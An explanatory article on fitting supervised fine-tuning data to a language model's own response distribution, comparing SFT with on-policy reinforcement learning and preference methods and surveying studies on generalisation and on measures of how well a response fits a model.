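# Fitting supervised fine-tuning data to a language model's own response distribution, and what on-policy reinforcement learning contributes

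## What is supervised fine-tuning, and what does "on-policy" mean?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adapts an existing language model. Developers collect prompts, pair each with a response they would like to see, called a demonstration, and train the model to make those responses more probable. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models after their initial pre-training, counts about 10,000 examples in the SFT stage of InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, most of them written by people. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them from other models such as GPT-4o. In both cases, the text came from a source other than the model being trained, which might rarely have produced it itself. Researchers now study how much that mismatch matters.

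### The loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To write, it draws one token, appends it and predicts again. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product with one factor per token:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The symbol π stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for the rule an agent uses to pick its actions. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt plus the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the finished response as the trajectory. Calling a language model a policy means viewing it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

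The SFT loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, averaged over the demonstrations. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each token adds its own loss, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 nats, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6. A four-token response whose tokens had probabilities 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.01 has probability 0.0036 and a loss of 5.63 nats, and the last token accounts for more than four fifths of that loss. Training also raises the raw score behind that token the most, because the increase is proportional to one minus the token's probability. The increase for a token at 0.01 is nearly twice that for a token at 0.5, and the increase for a token at 0.99 is almost zero.

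Practitioners leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to answer users rather than imitate them. The loss is otherwise the same as in pre-training, though the learning rate is usually much lower. For OLMo 2, an open model, Lambert gives a peak learning rate of 0.0003 in pre-training and 0.00001 in SFT. The formula has no term for who wrote the response, so authorship affects the loss only through the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens.

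### Two kinds of starting model

The starting model is the model before the fine-tuning in question. It can be a raw pre-trained model (a "base" model) or one that has already been trained further. A base model continues text, so if asked for the capital of France, it may well reply with more quiz questions. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which was prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied the right name, then continued with the governor of Florida, a list of dated events and what looks like fragments of web-page metadata. Tülu 3 405B, built by further training on the same Llama weights, answered in two sentences and stopped.

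"The model's own distribution" therefore means different things for a raw model and an instruction-trained one. A raw model produces roughly the text that would come next on the internet, so a researcher who wants usable answers has to put worked examples in the prompt or discard many of the outputs. An instruction-trained model answers with a consistent length, layout and tone, which it learned in earlier rounds of SFT and reinforcement learning. A dataset of tidy assistant answers can therefore be typical of the instruction-trained model's outputs but unlikely under the raw model's distribution. The instruction-trained model also has more learned behavior to lose, because new demonstrations can overwrite what it learned in those earlier rounds. Studies use both kinds of model, and a result for one may not hold for the other.

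### Learning from scores and from preferences

Reinforcement learning trains a model without demonstrations. The model samples responses, a scorer grades them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more probable. The scorer might be a program that checks maths answers or a second model trained on human judgements. REINFORCE, the simplest such algorithm, multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by its reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. Each response's weight, called its "advantage", is its reward minus that mean, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose two of eight attempts at a problem are right, and the scorer gives 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The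 right attempts then get a weight of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

REINFORCE is close to SFT when the reward is 1 or 0 and there is no baseline. The 2026 blog post *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* points out that it then acts as a filter, because only correct samples update the model. This is nearly the same as rejection sampling, in which developers sample responses from a model, keep those that pass a check, and run ordinary SFT on them. *DeepSeekMath* describes SFT, rejection sampling and GRPO in a single framework. Each method adjusts the log-probability of some text, and the methods differ in where the text comes from and in the coefficient that scales the adjustment, which is always 1 for SFT. An experimenter can therefore change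 the source of the text while keeping its weighting fixed, or the reverse.

Preference learning works from pairs: for one prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The older route trains a reward model on the pairs and then runs reinforcement learning against it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips both steps and trains on the pairs directly, with the loss

−log σ( β × [change in log-probability of chosen − change in log-probability of rejected] )

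Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The changes are measured relative to a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the starting model, and β sets how closely the model is kept to that reference during training. Before the first update, both changes are zero and the loss is 0.69. The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes, and Lambert notes that in practice the probabilities of both responses often fall, with the rejected one falling further. The pairs can come from any source. Tülu 3 mixed in responses from the model under training, while Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took the chosen responses from a large Qwen model and the rejected ones from a very small one.

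### A scale from off-policy to on-policy

On-policy data are responses sampled from the current version of the model being trained, and off-policy data are responses from any other source. It is better to think of the distinction as a matter of degree.

Most SFT uses text written by people or by other models, which is the most off-policy kind of data. Samples drawn once from the starting model, before any training, are closer to on-policy. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), Chen and colleagues call SFT on such samples Self-SFT. They compare it with Iterative-SFT, which draws fresh samples at the start of each epoch (a full pass through the training prompts), and with reinforcement learning, which draws them at every step. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin and colleagues vary how on-policy the data is. They train with DPO and copy the current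 weights into the model that generates responses only once every *s* updates. At *s* = 1, every response comes from the latest weights, while at larger values some responses come from older weights. DPO can be used with any value of *s* because its loss works on responses from any source, whereas GRPO's derivation assumes current samples.

Even training at the on-policy end is only approximately on-policy in practice. According to Lambert, developers commonly take one to four gradient steps on each batch of samples, and after the first step the samples come from a slightly older model. GRPO and related methods compensate with importance weighting, which reweights data from one distribution so that averages match those of another. They multiply each token's contribution by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it, and they clip this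 ratio to keep it close to 1. The software that generates text and the software that trains on it can also compute slightly different probabilities from identical weights.

The term is also used loosely. In the reinforcement learning literature, "on-policy" refers only to data generated by the current agent. Lambert observes that work on preference tuning also uses it for anything sampled from the checkpoint at which training began. *DeepSeekMath* calls those same samples "offline". Strictly, they are on-policy until the first update, then become more off-policy the further training moves the model. Zhao and colleagues use online versus offline for whether new data keep arriving during training, and on-policy versus off-policy for who generated the data.

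### Forward and reverse KL

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and its value depends on which of the two the average is taken over. Here, P is a reference distribution, such as the one a dataset was sampled from, and Q is the trained model's distribution.

Forward KL = Σ P(y) × log [ P(y) / Q(y) ]

Reverse KL = Σ Q(y) × log [ Q(y) / P(y) ]

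Suppose a prompt asks for 15% of 80 and only three responses are possible. Response A states the answer, 12. Response B works it out in steps and also reaches 12. Response C gives a wrong number. The reference splits its probability almost evenly between A and B. Two imperfect models try to match it:

| | A (brief, right) | B (worked, right) | C (wrong) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
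| Reference | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | | |
| Narrow model | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Broad model | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 1.18 |

Forward KL is lower for the broad model, even though that model is wrong 40% of the time, because the narrow model almost never produces B, which the reference produces half the time. Reverse KL is lower for the narrow model. It averages over the model's own responses, so the missing B adds little to the narrow model's divergence, while every C adds a lot to the broad model's. This is why forward KL is usually called "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking". *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that minimising reverse KL requires responses from the learner, whereas a fixed dataset is enough for forward KL.

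In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), Tajwar and colleagues analyse a small discrete case like this one and observe that a model able to match the reference exactly should reach it under either forward or reverse KL. Reverse KL removes probability faster from responses that the reference disfavours. The direction of the divergence therefore matters most when the model cannot match the reference or when training stops early, as it usually does in fine-tuning.

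SFT minimises forward KL to the data, and the proof takes one line. Split the logarithm of the quotient:

Forward KL = Σ P(y) log P(y) − Σ P(y) log Q(y)

The first sum depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. The second, with its minus sign, is the SFT loss, so lowering the SFT loss lowers the forward KL by the same amount. In the example, the SFT loss is 2.34 nats for the narrow model and 1.20 for the broad one. Subtracting the data's entropy, the 0.74 nats of unpredictability that no model can remove, gives forward KLs of 1.59 and 0.46. Tajwar and colleagues show that offline training on a weighted log-likelihood, where some demonstrations count more than others, still optimises a forward KL.

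Reinforcement learning has a counterpart, provided the objective includes a penalty, of strength β, for reverse KL from the starting model. Lambert derives the best policy under that objective: take the starting model's probability for each response, multiply by exp(reward/β), and rescale so that the total is 1. Maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising reverse KL to that policy. Say the starting model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30, right answers earn 1, wrong ones 0, and β is 0.5. The target comes out at 0.81, 0.14 and 0.05. The wrong answer has mostly gone, and A is still six times as probable as B, because the two earned the same reward. SFT on the reference data would instead pull A and B towards equality, whatever the model's habits had been. (Many recipes for training reasoning models now drop the penalty altogether, and then the identity no longer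 holds as stated.)

Training on a demonstration therefore teaches a model both to be correct and to use the demonstrator's wording, while a reward for correctness teaches only the first. According to the blog post, on-policy data, more than anything special about reinforcement learning, lets a model gain a skill without moving far from where it started. If so, plain SFT might capture much of the benefit with better-chosen text, though this is not obvious. A response the model would have written anyway has a low loss and changes the weights only slightly, so training on it may do little damage, or it may teach little. A fair test has to compare equally correct responses to the same prompts and measure whether the ones the model would itself have written make better training data. The prompts have to match because a model's own correct answers cluster on problems it can already solve.

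## Why might it matter who wrote the training responses?

The worry about outside responses is older than language models and comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying recordings of an expert, such as a person steering a car. The recordings cover only the situations the expert got into. A competent driver doesn't drift towards the edge of the road, so a program that does soon has no example of how to get back.

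### Errors that compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the standard account. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the learner disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits. Training on the expert's states then guarantees only that

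learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + T²ε

The square appears because the learner makes about Tε slips, and each one can spoil up to T later steps. If the learner instead has error rate ε on the states that it reaches itself, the guarantee becomes

learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + uTε

u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is small when the expert can recover within a few steps, but if even the expert cannot recover, it can be as large as T, and the second guarantee is then no better than the first.

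With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the first bound allows 10 units of extra cost, and the second allows 0.1 if u is 1. These are upper limits, but the quadratic growth does occur in a case Ross and colleagues cite, where a model predicts each output from the one before it. The expected number of mistakes is T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)]/(4ε) + 1/2, which is 4.7 at those values. With an error rate of 0.01 it is about 29, although the same model would average only one mistake if someone corrected its history at every step.

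Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It trains a learner on expert demonstrations, runs the learner, and has the expert say what it would have done in each state the learner reached. It then adds those answers to the dataset and retrains the learner on everything. DAgger beat earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

In DAgger, the learner generates the states, but an expert still supplies every label. A language model that trains on its own answers also learns from states it generated, but it has no expert to label them. Discarding wrong answers only partly makes up for this, because it doesn't show the model how to correct them. The imitation-learning result therefore gives more direct support to training on a teacher's corrections of the model's own text than to SFT on text the model wrote itself.

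### Exposure bias

The same mismatch occurs in language models, where researchers call it exposure bias. During SFT, the model predicts each token from the earlier tokens of a demonstration, but when it answers a user, it predicts from the tokens it has already written. A model trained only on sound derivations may continue poorly after writing a faulty line of algebra.

*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) describes every training method, including SFT, by where it gets its states (prompts with the text so far) and its training signal. SFT takes both from the dataset. Reinforcement learning takes states from the model and its signal from a reward. On-policy distillation takes states from responses sampled by a student model and its signal from a teacher model.

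To test the idea, Nie used a Qwen3 base model with 0.6 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Nie deliberately damaged a teacher model by running SFT for five epochs at a high learning rate, which lowered its GSM8K score from the starting model's 44.8% to 42.0%. A student then wrote partial answers and learned from the teacher's continuations of them. The student scored 46.6% and also beat the teacher on tests of truthfulness and general knowledge. Nie's explanation is that the teacher was still useful over short stretches of an answer, even though it made errors when it wrote whole answers alone.

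Other runs in the same study complicate this result. The top GSM8K score, 51.2%, came from a gentler SFT run on ordinary off-policy demonstrations, with almost no loss on the other tests. Distillation from that model only tied its score. When a student trained on on-policy states learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities instead of longer continuations, its GSM8K score fell to 4%. Evidently, harm did not depend only on whether the training states were on-policy.

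There is also a theoretical objection. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) takes its title from the field's name for plain supervised imitation, and it analyses the logarithmic loss that SFT uses. Ross and colleagues' bound takes a per-step error rate as given and asks how bad things could get. The newer analysis asks how closely n complete demonstrations pin down complete trajectories. With probability 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance (another measure of the gap between two distributions) between the learner's trajectories and the expert's is at most

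2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose among. Doubling the number of demonstrations halves this bound, and the length of the task does not appear in it. The length-free guarantee holds for a deterministic expert, one who always does the same thing in the same state. People writing answers are nothing like that, so the result doesn't dispose of exposure bias. It does show that compounding is not an automatic consequence of training on someone else's text.

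Both analyses also count any departure from the expert as a potential loss, but a language model can usually word a correct sentence differently without making it worse. The case for on-policy states is strongest on long tasks where the model can recover from a mistake but the demonstrations never show the recovery.

### What preference learning found

Researchers could test more cleanly whether the source of the responses matters by studying preference learning. Offline methods such as DPO and online methods that use a reward model can start from the same preference pairs, but only the online methods sample new responses from the model being trained. They get no additional human judgements, so it is not obvious why they should do better.

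Online training does better than offline training, at least in the experiments in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024). Tang and colleagues used IPO, a relative of DPO, for both kinds of training, so that only the sampling differed. A preference model with 11 billion parameters replaced human raters, and most of the policies had 770 million parameters. On four datasets, online training reached higher peak performance, and its policies generally won more comparisons for a given KL divergence from the starting model.

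They then tested possible explanations for the gap. One was that online training sees a wider range of responses, so they saved everything an online run had generated, shuffled it and trained offline on the result. This barely helped except on one dataset of chatbot comparisons. To test whether offline training needed better responses, they used pairs written by the finished online model, but the win rate stayed low. They also checked whether the offline models were worse at telling good responses from poor ones. The offline models ranked 60 to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while the online models stayed just below 50% but wrote better answers. The gap narrowed slowly as they scaled the policy up to 11 billion parameters.

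The remaining possible explanation was the loss, which raises the probability of one response and lowers that of the other. Tang and colleagues replaced it with a loss that only raises the probability of the preferred response, which amounts to SFT on the winner of each pair. Offline training still trailed online training on two of three datasets, but this time training on the shuffled online data roughly matched live online training. When a model only learns to imitate, the contents of the dataset seem to matter more than whether each response comes from the current model. However, the shuffled dataset came from a succession of improving models, so producing it requires running the online algorithm first.

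The offline data did work better when each pair included at least one response from the starting model than when later, stronger versions wrote both. This is the closest these experiments come to showing directly that fit matters, though they trained on pairs with a contrastive loss rather than with supervised fine-tuning.

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar and colleagues found that fresh samples helped most when the starting model rarely wrote good responses. They varied how many responses they sampled before updating, so larger batches contained staler text. Fresher samples gave clearly better results in an artificial task that favoured very short responses, which the starting model rarely wrote, but freshness hardly mattered in one that favoured responses of average length. Similarly, DPO beat running SFT on the preferred responses when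 good responses were improbable under the starting model, and the two tied when good responses were already common. Samples did not have to be perfectly fresh even in the short-response task, where eight gradient steps on each batch worked about as well as one.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives the starkest example of the harm from mismatched pairs. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is an online reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each batch can move the model. Xu and colleagues took a Llama 2 model trained on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and trained it further on safety preferences from a different source. The model gave safe responses 99.5% of the time after PPO, but only 55.4% of the time after DPO. SFT on safe responses from the preference dataset before DPO raised the DPO result to 71.8%. From there, four rounds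 of DPO on newly sampled responses raised it to 99.9%.

They explain the failure with a toy case. A model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and never produces a third. The only training pair prefers the first response to the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum once the second has zero probability, even if the third has 0.9 and the first only 0.1. The third response is not in the training pair, so the loss does not stop its probability from rising. Ordinary SFT does not have this problem, because its loss falls only when the demonstration becomes more probable. Some of the damage that off-policy data does to DPO is therefore not evidence that it would damage SFT in the same way.

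Even with fresh samples, the iterated DPO model was safe but much less helpful than the PPO model. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, PPO scored 22.4%, SFT 15.2%, iterated DPO 3.2% and offline DPO zero. But PPO needed careful tuning. On the introductory problems in APPS, another programming benchmark, SFT scored 38.6%. A basic version of PPO with small batches scored only 18.0%, while the tuned version scored 44.4%.

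These 2024 results come from models that are now small and old, and they are useful today mainly for the explanations the experiments tested. In 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues varied how often they updated the sampling model's weights. They found that occasional updates worked about as well as constant ones, and that both clearly beat offline DPO. Tang and colleagues had seen a hint of this when heavy shuffling of their online data hurt performance but light shuffling did not.

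### What changes when the idea moves to SFT

GRAPE, a 2025 paper that introduced a method for picking the best-fitting response from a pool, explicitly drew the analogy from preference learning to SFT. The analogy is a reasonable hypothesis, but SFT lacks much of the mechanism behind the preference-learning results.

Online reinforcement learning uses a reward to distinguish a model's good responses from its bad ones. SFT has no reward and treats every response as correct, so self-written text carries no information until somebody filters it. This is exactly true when a model trains on unfiltered samples from its current distribution, because the average gradient is then zero and the updates push it in no particular direction. Anything it learns must come from the filter or from some advantage the writer had, such as seeing the solution.

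SFT also has no rejected responses. Reinforcement learning and DPO both lower the probability of specific bad outputs, and Tajwar and colleagues found that this helped separately from fresh sampling and that combining the two worked best. Switching an SFT dataset to the model's own correct answers makes the data on-policy, but it still gives the model no specific bad outputs to make less likely. If an experiment's gains came mostly from making bad outputs less likely, SFT should not be expected to reproduce them.

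The starting models can also differ, since preference training usually begins with a model that already follows instructions, whereas SFT may begin with a base model that rarely produces a usable answer. Xu and colleagues encountered something similar in programming. For many problems, the base model never sampled a correct solution, so they had to take one from the dataset.

Tajwar and colleagues found that offline imitation worked well when good responses were already probable under the model, which suggests that demonstrations that fit the model well are safe to train on. Online sampling helped when good responses were improbable, because each update made slightly better responses available for the next batch. A dataset selected once for its closeness to the starting model doesn't improve in this way, so it may avoid the harm of off-policy data but still miss the main benefit of on-policy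 training.

### Does SFT memorise where reinforcement learning generalises?

The claim that SFT generalises worse than reinforcement learning owes much of its currency to Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama 3.2 Vision, an 11-billion-parameter model, on two tasks and then changed the rules. In a card game, the model combines four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street-navigation task, training used compass directions and the test used "left" and "right". Both methods began at the same SFT checkpoint and used equal computation. The scores below are the percentage of card puzzles solved, or of navigation steps taken correctly, under the new rule:

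| Task | Shared starting point | After RL | After further SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation from text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation from images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

RL also did better than SFT when the appearance of the scenes changed. Training on routes in New York raised success in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8% with RL, but lowered it to 11.1% with SFT.

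The contrast doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the responses, because the RL model also received rewards and could revise an answer after feedback from a checking program. In the text card game, RL improved performance under the new rule by 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking but by only 0.48 points with one. RL also depended on SFT. Without it, every run failed because the model rambled and the checker could not find an answer to score. When Chu and colleagues started RL from a checkpoint with far too much SFT, RL could not restore performance under the new rule.

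The drop in navigation from 80.8% to 1.3% seems to come more from the model still writing "north" when only "left" and "right" were allowed than from lost skill. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. After SFT on bare answers, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters solved 98% of familiar Sokoban puzzles and none in which numbers replaced the words for the four moves. When Lin and colleagues gave the model the new instructions but scored it by the old ones, it succeeded 93% of the time. The model could still solve the puzzles but did not adjust to the changed instructions, which had never varied in training.

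They tried two repairs: varying the instructions during training, and replacing bare answers with worked reasoning. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the Qwen model first and Llama 3.1 8B second:

| Training | Sokoban with numbered moves | Cards with Chu and colleagues' new rule |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, bare answers | 0 / 0 | 6 / 0 |
| SFT, varied instructions | 89 / 91 | 7 / 6 |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 80 / 43 | 86 / 86 |
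| SFT, both changes | 98 / 95 | 89 / 89 |
| RL after brief SFT | 69 / 28 | 80 / 76 |

Lin and colleagues say varied instructions resolve the failures Chu and colleagues reported. Their results support this for Sokoban, but on the card test that Chu and colleagues actually used, varied instructions did almost nothing and worked reasoning closed the gap. The card test's new rule also requires arithmetic with numbers above 10, and a model that has only produced finished answers gets little practice searching for one.

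The reasoning came from a third model, Qwen3-8B, which Lin and colleagues trained with RL on each task. They sampled 16 responses per prompt and kept the correct ones. This text was off-policy for both students, and they generalised from it equally well in the card game, which is decent evidence that outside authorship did not cause the original failure. Penalising movement away from the starting model during SFT helped less than varying the instructions did. However, the RL baseline was weak in places (the Llama version solved only 43% of familiar Sokoban puzzles), and Lin and colleagues chose which checkpoints to report by average performance on these same tests.

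Training settings could also explain the gap between SFT and RL. Nie's gentle and aggressive SFT runs had opposite effects on the same small model, so a comparison that overtrains the SFT model can create a gap. But settings don't fully explain the results in Chu and colleagues' study. SFT on the image version of the card game lagged behind RL even under the original rule, and ten further runs with different learning rates and trainable components did not fix this. For models that handle images, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) offers an explanation based on the training data and proposes filtering the SFT examples to narrow the gap.

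In the newest reply, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examine the role of data quantity. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and tested it on twelve reasoning tasks outside maths. RL with GRPO raised the average on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per problem did about as well as RL in maths but worse on the other tasks. However, RL had used eight attempts at each problem. With as many correct answers as the RL run had generated, about 39,000, SFT came close to RL on the tasks outside maths. It matched RL there when about 98,000 incorrect attempts were added to equal the RL run's total. Hou and colleagues suggest that wrong attempts still contain sound intermediate steps.

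Their explanation is that SFT generalises to the solution methods its data covers well, whoever wrote the answers. A language model identified 138 different methods in the training answers, many of them rare. Larger datasets contained more of the rare methods, and models trained on those datasets used them more often, and more often successfully, on general reasoning questions.

Who wrote the answers also had an effect. Hou and colleagues compared training on correct answers to nearly the same problems from two sources: Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and an RL-trained copy of the student. The student generalised better from the copy's answers. A blend of 70% from the copy and 30% from the stronger model did better still, and with the full 138,000 examples, a 90/10 blend beat RL itself.

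Formatting may explain some of this. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the student scored 19.4% after SFT on the copy's answers and 1.1% after SFT on Qwen3-14B's. Guessing would give about 10%, so a score of 1.1% most likely means that few answers were in the format the grader required. Formatting may also explain part of the RL model's improvement from 9.2% before training to 45.7%.

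The winning recipe also needs a model that has finished RL training to write most of the data, as did Lin and colleagues' reasoning traces and Tang and colleagues' shuffled dataset. SFT can evidently teach a model much of what another model learns through RL, but these experiments don't show whether SFT could achieve the same results without RL. Hou and colleagues infer that the copy's answers suit the student because one model was trained from the other. Those answers may also differ from Qwen3-14B's in length, layout or difficulty, and separating the effects of these differences from the effect of fit requires a way to measure fit.

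## How can one tell whether a response fits a model?

The total log-probability that the starting model gives a response is a quick but poor measure of fit. It is the SFT loss with the sign changed, and computing it takes a single pass through the model and no sampling. However, every extra token lowers the total. A ten-token answer averaging −1 nat per token has a total of −10, while a hundred-token answer averaging −0.3 has a total of −30, even though its tokens are much more predictable.

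### Perplexity and predictable text

Dividing the total log-probability by the number of tokens gives an average that doesn't penalize length. Perplexity is the exponential of minus this average. A perplexity of 2 means that the average uncertainty per token is the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens. The two answers above have perplexities of 2.72 and 1.35.

*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) found that, for many models and tasks, datasets with lower perplexity under the base model produced larger gains. Perplexity predicted those gains better than response length or similarity in topic to the test did.

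Text can be predictable for reasons unrelated to what the model would write. In *The Signal is in the Steps*, Just, Ko and Jia (2025) scored the sentence "1+1 is 3, so the answer is 3". The first "3" had a probability of 4.9%, but the second had a probability of 97.7% because it only copies the first. In a real solution that stated the answer, 177, three times, the probability of the last digit rose from 16% to 90% to 99.99%. Repetition therefore lowers perplexity, even in a response that repeats itself far more than the model would.

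Average log-probability failed to rank teacher models correctly on long reasoning traces, which contain a lot of restatement. Among answers from a single teacher, those with a higher average made better training data. But when Just and colleagues compared three teachers, Qwen3-32B's answers had the highest average under both Qwen2.5 students, yet training on them gave the worst results. The researchers then scored each reasoning step given only the prompt and a few preceding steps, and averaged over steps, which ranked the teachers correctly. However, a model writing an answer conditions on everything it has written so far, so this local score is no longer the probability that the model would produce the response. To save money, *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) picks a teacher by the average loss on early tokens alone, which avoids generating full traces from every candidate.

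### Self-aligned perplexity

*Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Ren, Chen and Liu, 2025) reports the same problem with shorter answers. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, deliberately redundant answers had a lower perplexity under Mistral 7B (4.55) than GPT-4o's direct answers (6.28), even though Mistral was unlikely to write in the redundant style.

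They also object in principle that perplexity counts only one exact wording. A model might often write close paraphrases of a response while giving that particular string a tiny probability. They would prefer to measure the average similarity, s, between the candidate ŷ and the responses y that the model would write:

familiarity(ŷ) = Σ P(y) × s(y, ŷ)

If s is 1 for identical text and 0 for anything else, this reduces to the candidate's own probability.

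Self-aligned perplexity is a substitute for that sum that takes less computation. The starting model first answers a different question from the same dataset. The researcher puts this answer into the prompt as an example, with an instruction to follow its style strictly, and then computes the candidate's perplexity after that prompt. Because the example answers another question, the model can't copy its conclusion, and the candidate can resemble the example mainly in style and pattern of reasoning.

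The example in the prompt has a large effect. When it was a direct answer from GPT-4o, perplexity rose to 6.72 for the redundant PIQA answers and fell to 5.96 for the direct ones, reversing their order. Self-aligned perplexity also gave the right prediction in some cases where plain perplexity gave the wrong one. On GSM8K, Mistral reached 62.7% accuracy after training on step-by-step answers and 59.2% after training on Claude's direct answers. Plain perplexity was lower for Claude's answers (1.96 against 2.09), while self-aligned perplexity was lower for the step-by-step ones (2.26 against 2.45).

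Ren and colleagues chose those cases as illustrations. Across all the tasks where extra data made a noticeable difference, the rank correlation between the measure and the training results averaged 0.42, where 1 is a perfect ranking. That is modest, but trial training runs on 100 examples did no better, at 0.22 or 0.36 depending on the settings.

### Distribution Discriminant Theory

Some positions are also harder to predict than others. After "The capital of France is", one continuation is much more likely than the rest, while after "She opened the door and saw", hundreds are reasonable. An improbable token is therefore stranger after the first phrase than after the second, but perplexity doesn't account for this difference. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *Towards On-Policy SFT* with what they call Distribution Discriminant Theory.

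They treat fit as a hypothesis test. Let p be the model's distribution over the next token at some position. Under the first hypothesis, the token x is a sample from p. Under the second, it comes from some other distribution, q. A good score S takes clearly different values in the two cases, compared with its ordinary variation on the model's own text:

signal-to-noise ratio = (mean of S under q − mean of S under p)² / variance of S under p

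They then compare all scores of the form log p(x) + C(p), where C can be any number that depends on the distribution but not on which token turned up. The best choice for C is the entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(v) log p(v), which is the model's average loss on its own samples at that position. This gives the centred log-likelihood:

φ = log p(x) + H(p)

C adds the same amount to both means, so the numerator doesn't depend on it. The variance of plain log-probability is the variance of entropy across positions plus the variance from sampling at each position. Adding the entropy brings every position's mean to zero, which removes the first part, and no choice of C can reduce the second.

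Suppose a token has probability 0.01 in two different places:

| Position | Log-probability | Entropy | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token at 0.91, nine at 0.01 | −4.6 | 0.5 | −4.1 |
| A hundred tokens at 0.01 | −4.6 | 4.6 | 0 |

In the first position, the favourite scores +0.41 and each of the other nine scores −4.1. A model sampling from this distribution picks the favourite 91% of the time, so its average score is zero. The average is zero at every position, because the average of log p(x) under p is −H(p) by definition.

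On outside text, Zhang and colleagues state that the average score is −KL(q‖p), so the running total drifts steadily downwards. The derivation in their appendix has a further term:

average φ under q = −KL(q‖p) + H(p) − H(q)

The simpler formula is therefore right only when the two distributions have equal entropy, and the difference can be large. If an outside writer at the first position uses the favourite half the time and spreads the other half over the nine alternatives, the KL divergence is 0.56, but the average score is −1.85. A writer who always uses the favourite averages +0.41, which is above the average for the model's own samples, so very predictable outside text can pass as the model's own.

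Sampling settings matter for the same reason. The zero average strictly applies at temperature 1, but developers often sample at a lower temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely. On one set of hard questions, answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged +0.012 at temperature 0.7 and +0.067 at 0.1.

For a whole response, the theory also limits false alarms. If V is the sum of the token variances and B is a cap on the size of any one score, the chance that the model's own response totals −γ or less is at most

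exp( −γ² / (2V + 2Bγ/3) )

For 500 tokens, each with a variance of 0.5 and a cap of 5, the chance of a total below −100 is at most about six in a million. Outside text, however, is not guaranteed to fall below that threshold.

The optimality claim covers only scores that add something to the log-probability. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), a method for detecting machine-written text, had already used log-probability plus entropy but divided the result by its standard deviation, so the claim does not cover its score. The detector *FIBER* (2026) still uses that score as its main signal.

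*Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) plotted the same difference, with the sign reversed, for human-written text, and the values centred near zero. This is roughly what one would expect from a model pre-trained to predict human text. If the starting model has only been pre-trained, a score near zero may therefore be weak evidence that the model wrote the text. An instruction-trained model has a more distinctive style, so the score should separate its text from human text more easily.

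Zhang and colleagues compared dataset responses with answers that Qwen, DeepSeek, Mistral and Llama models gave to the same questions, and found that the summed score distinguished the two groups. They then used the score to reweight the training loss (In-Distribution Finetuning) and to justify a way of rewriting outside answers (Hinted Decoding).

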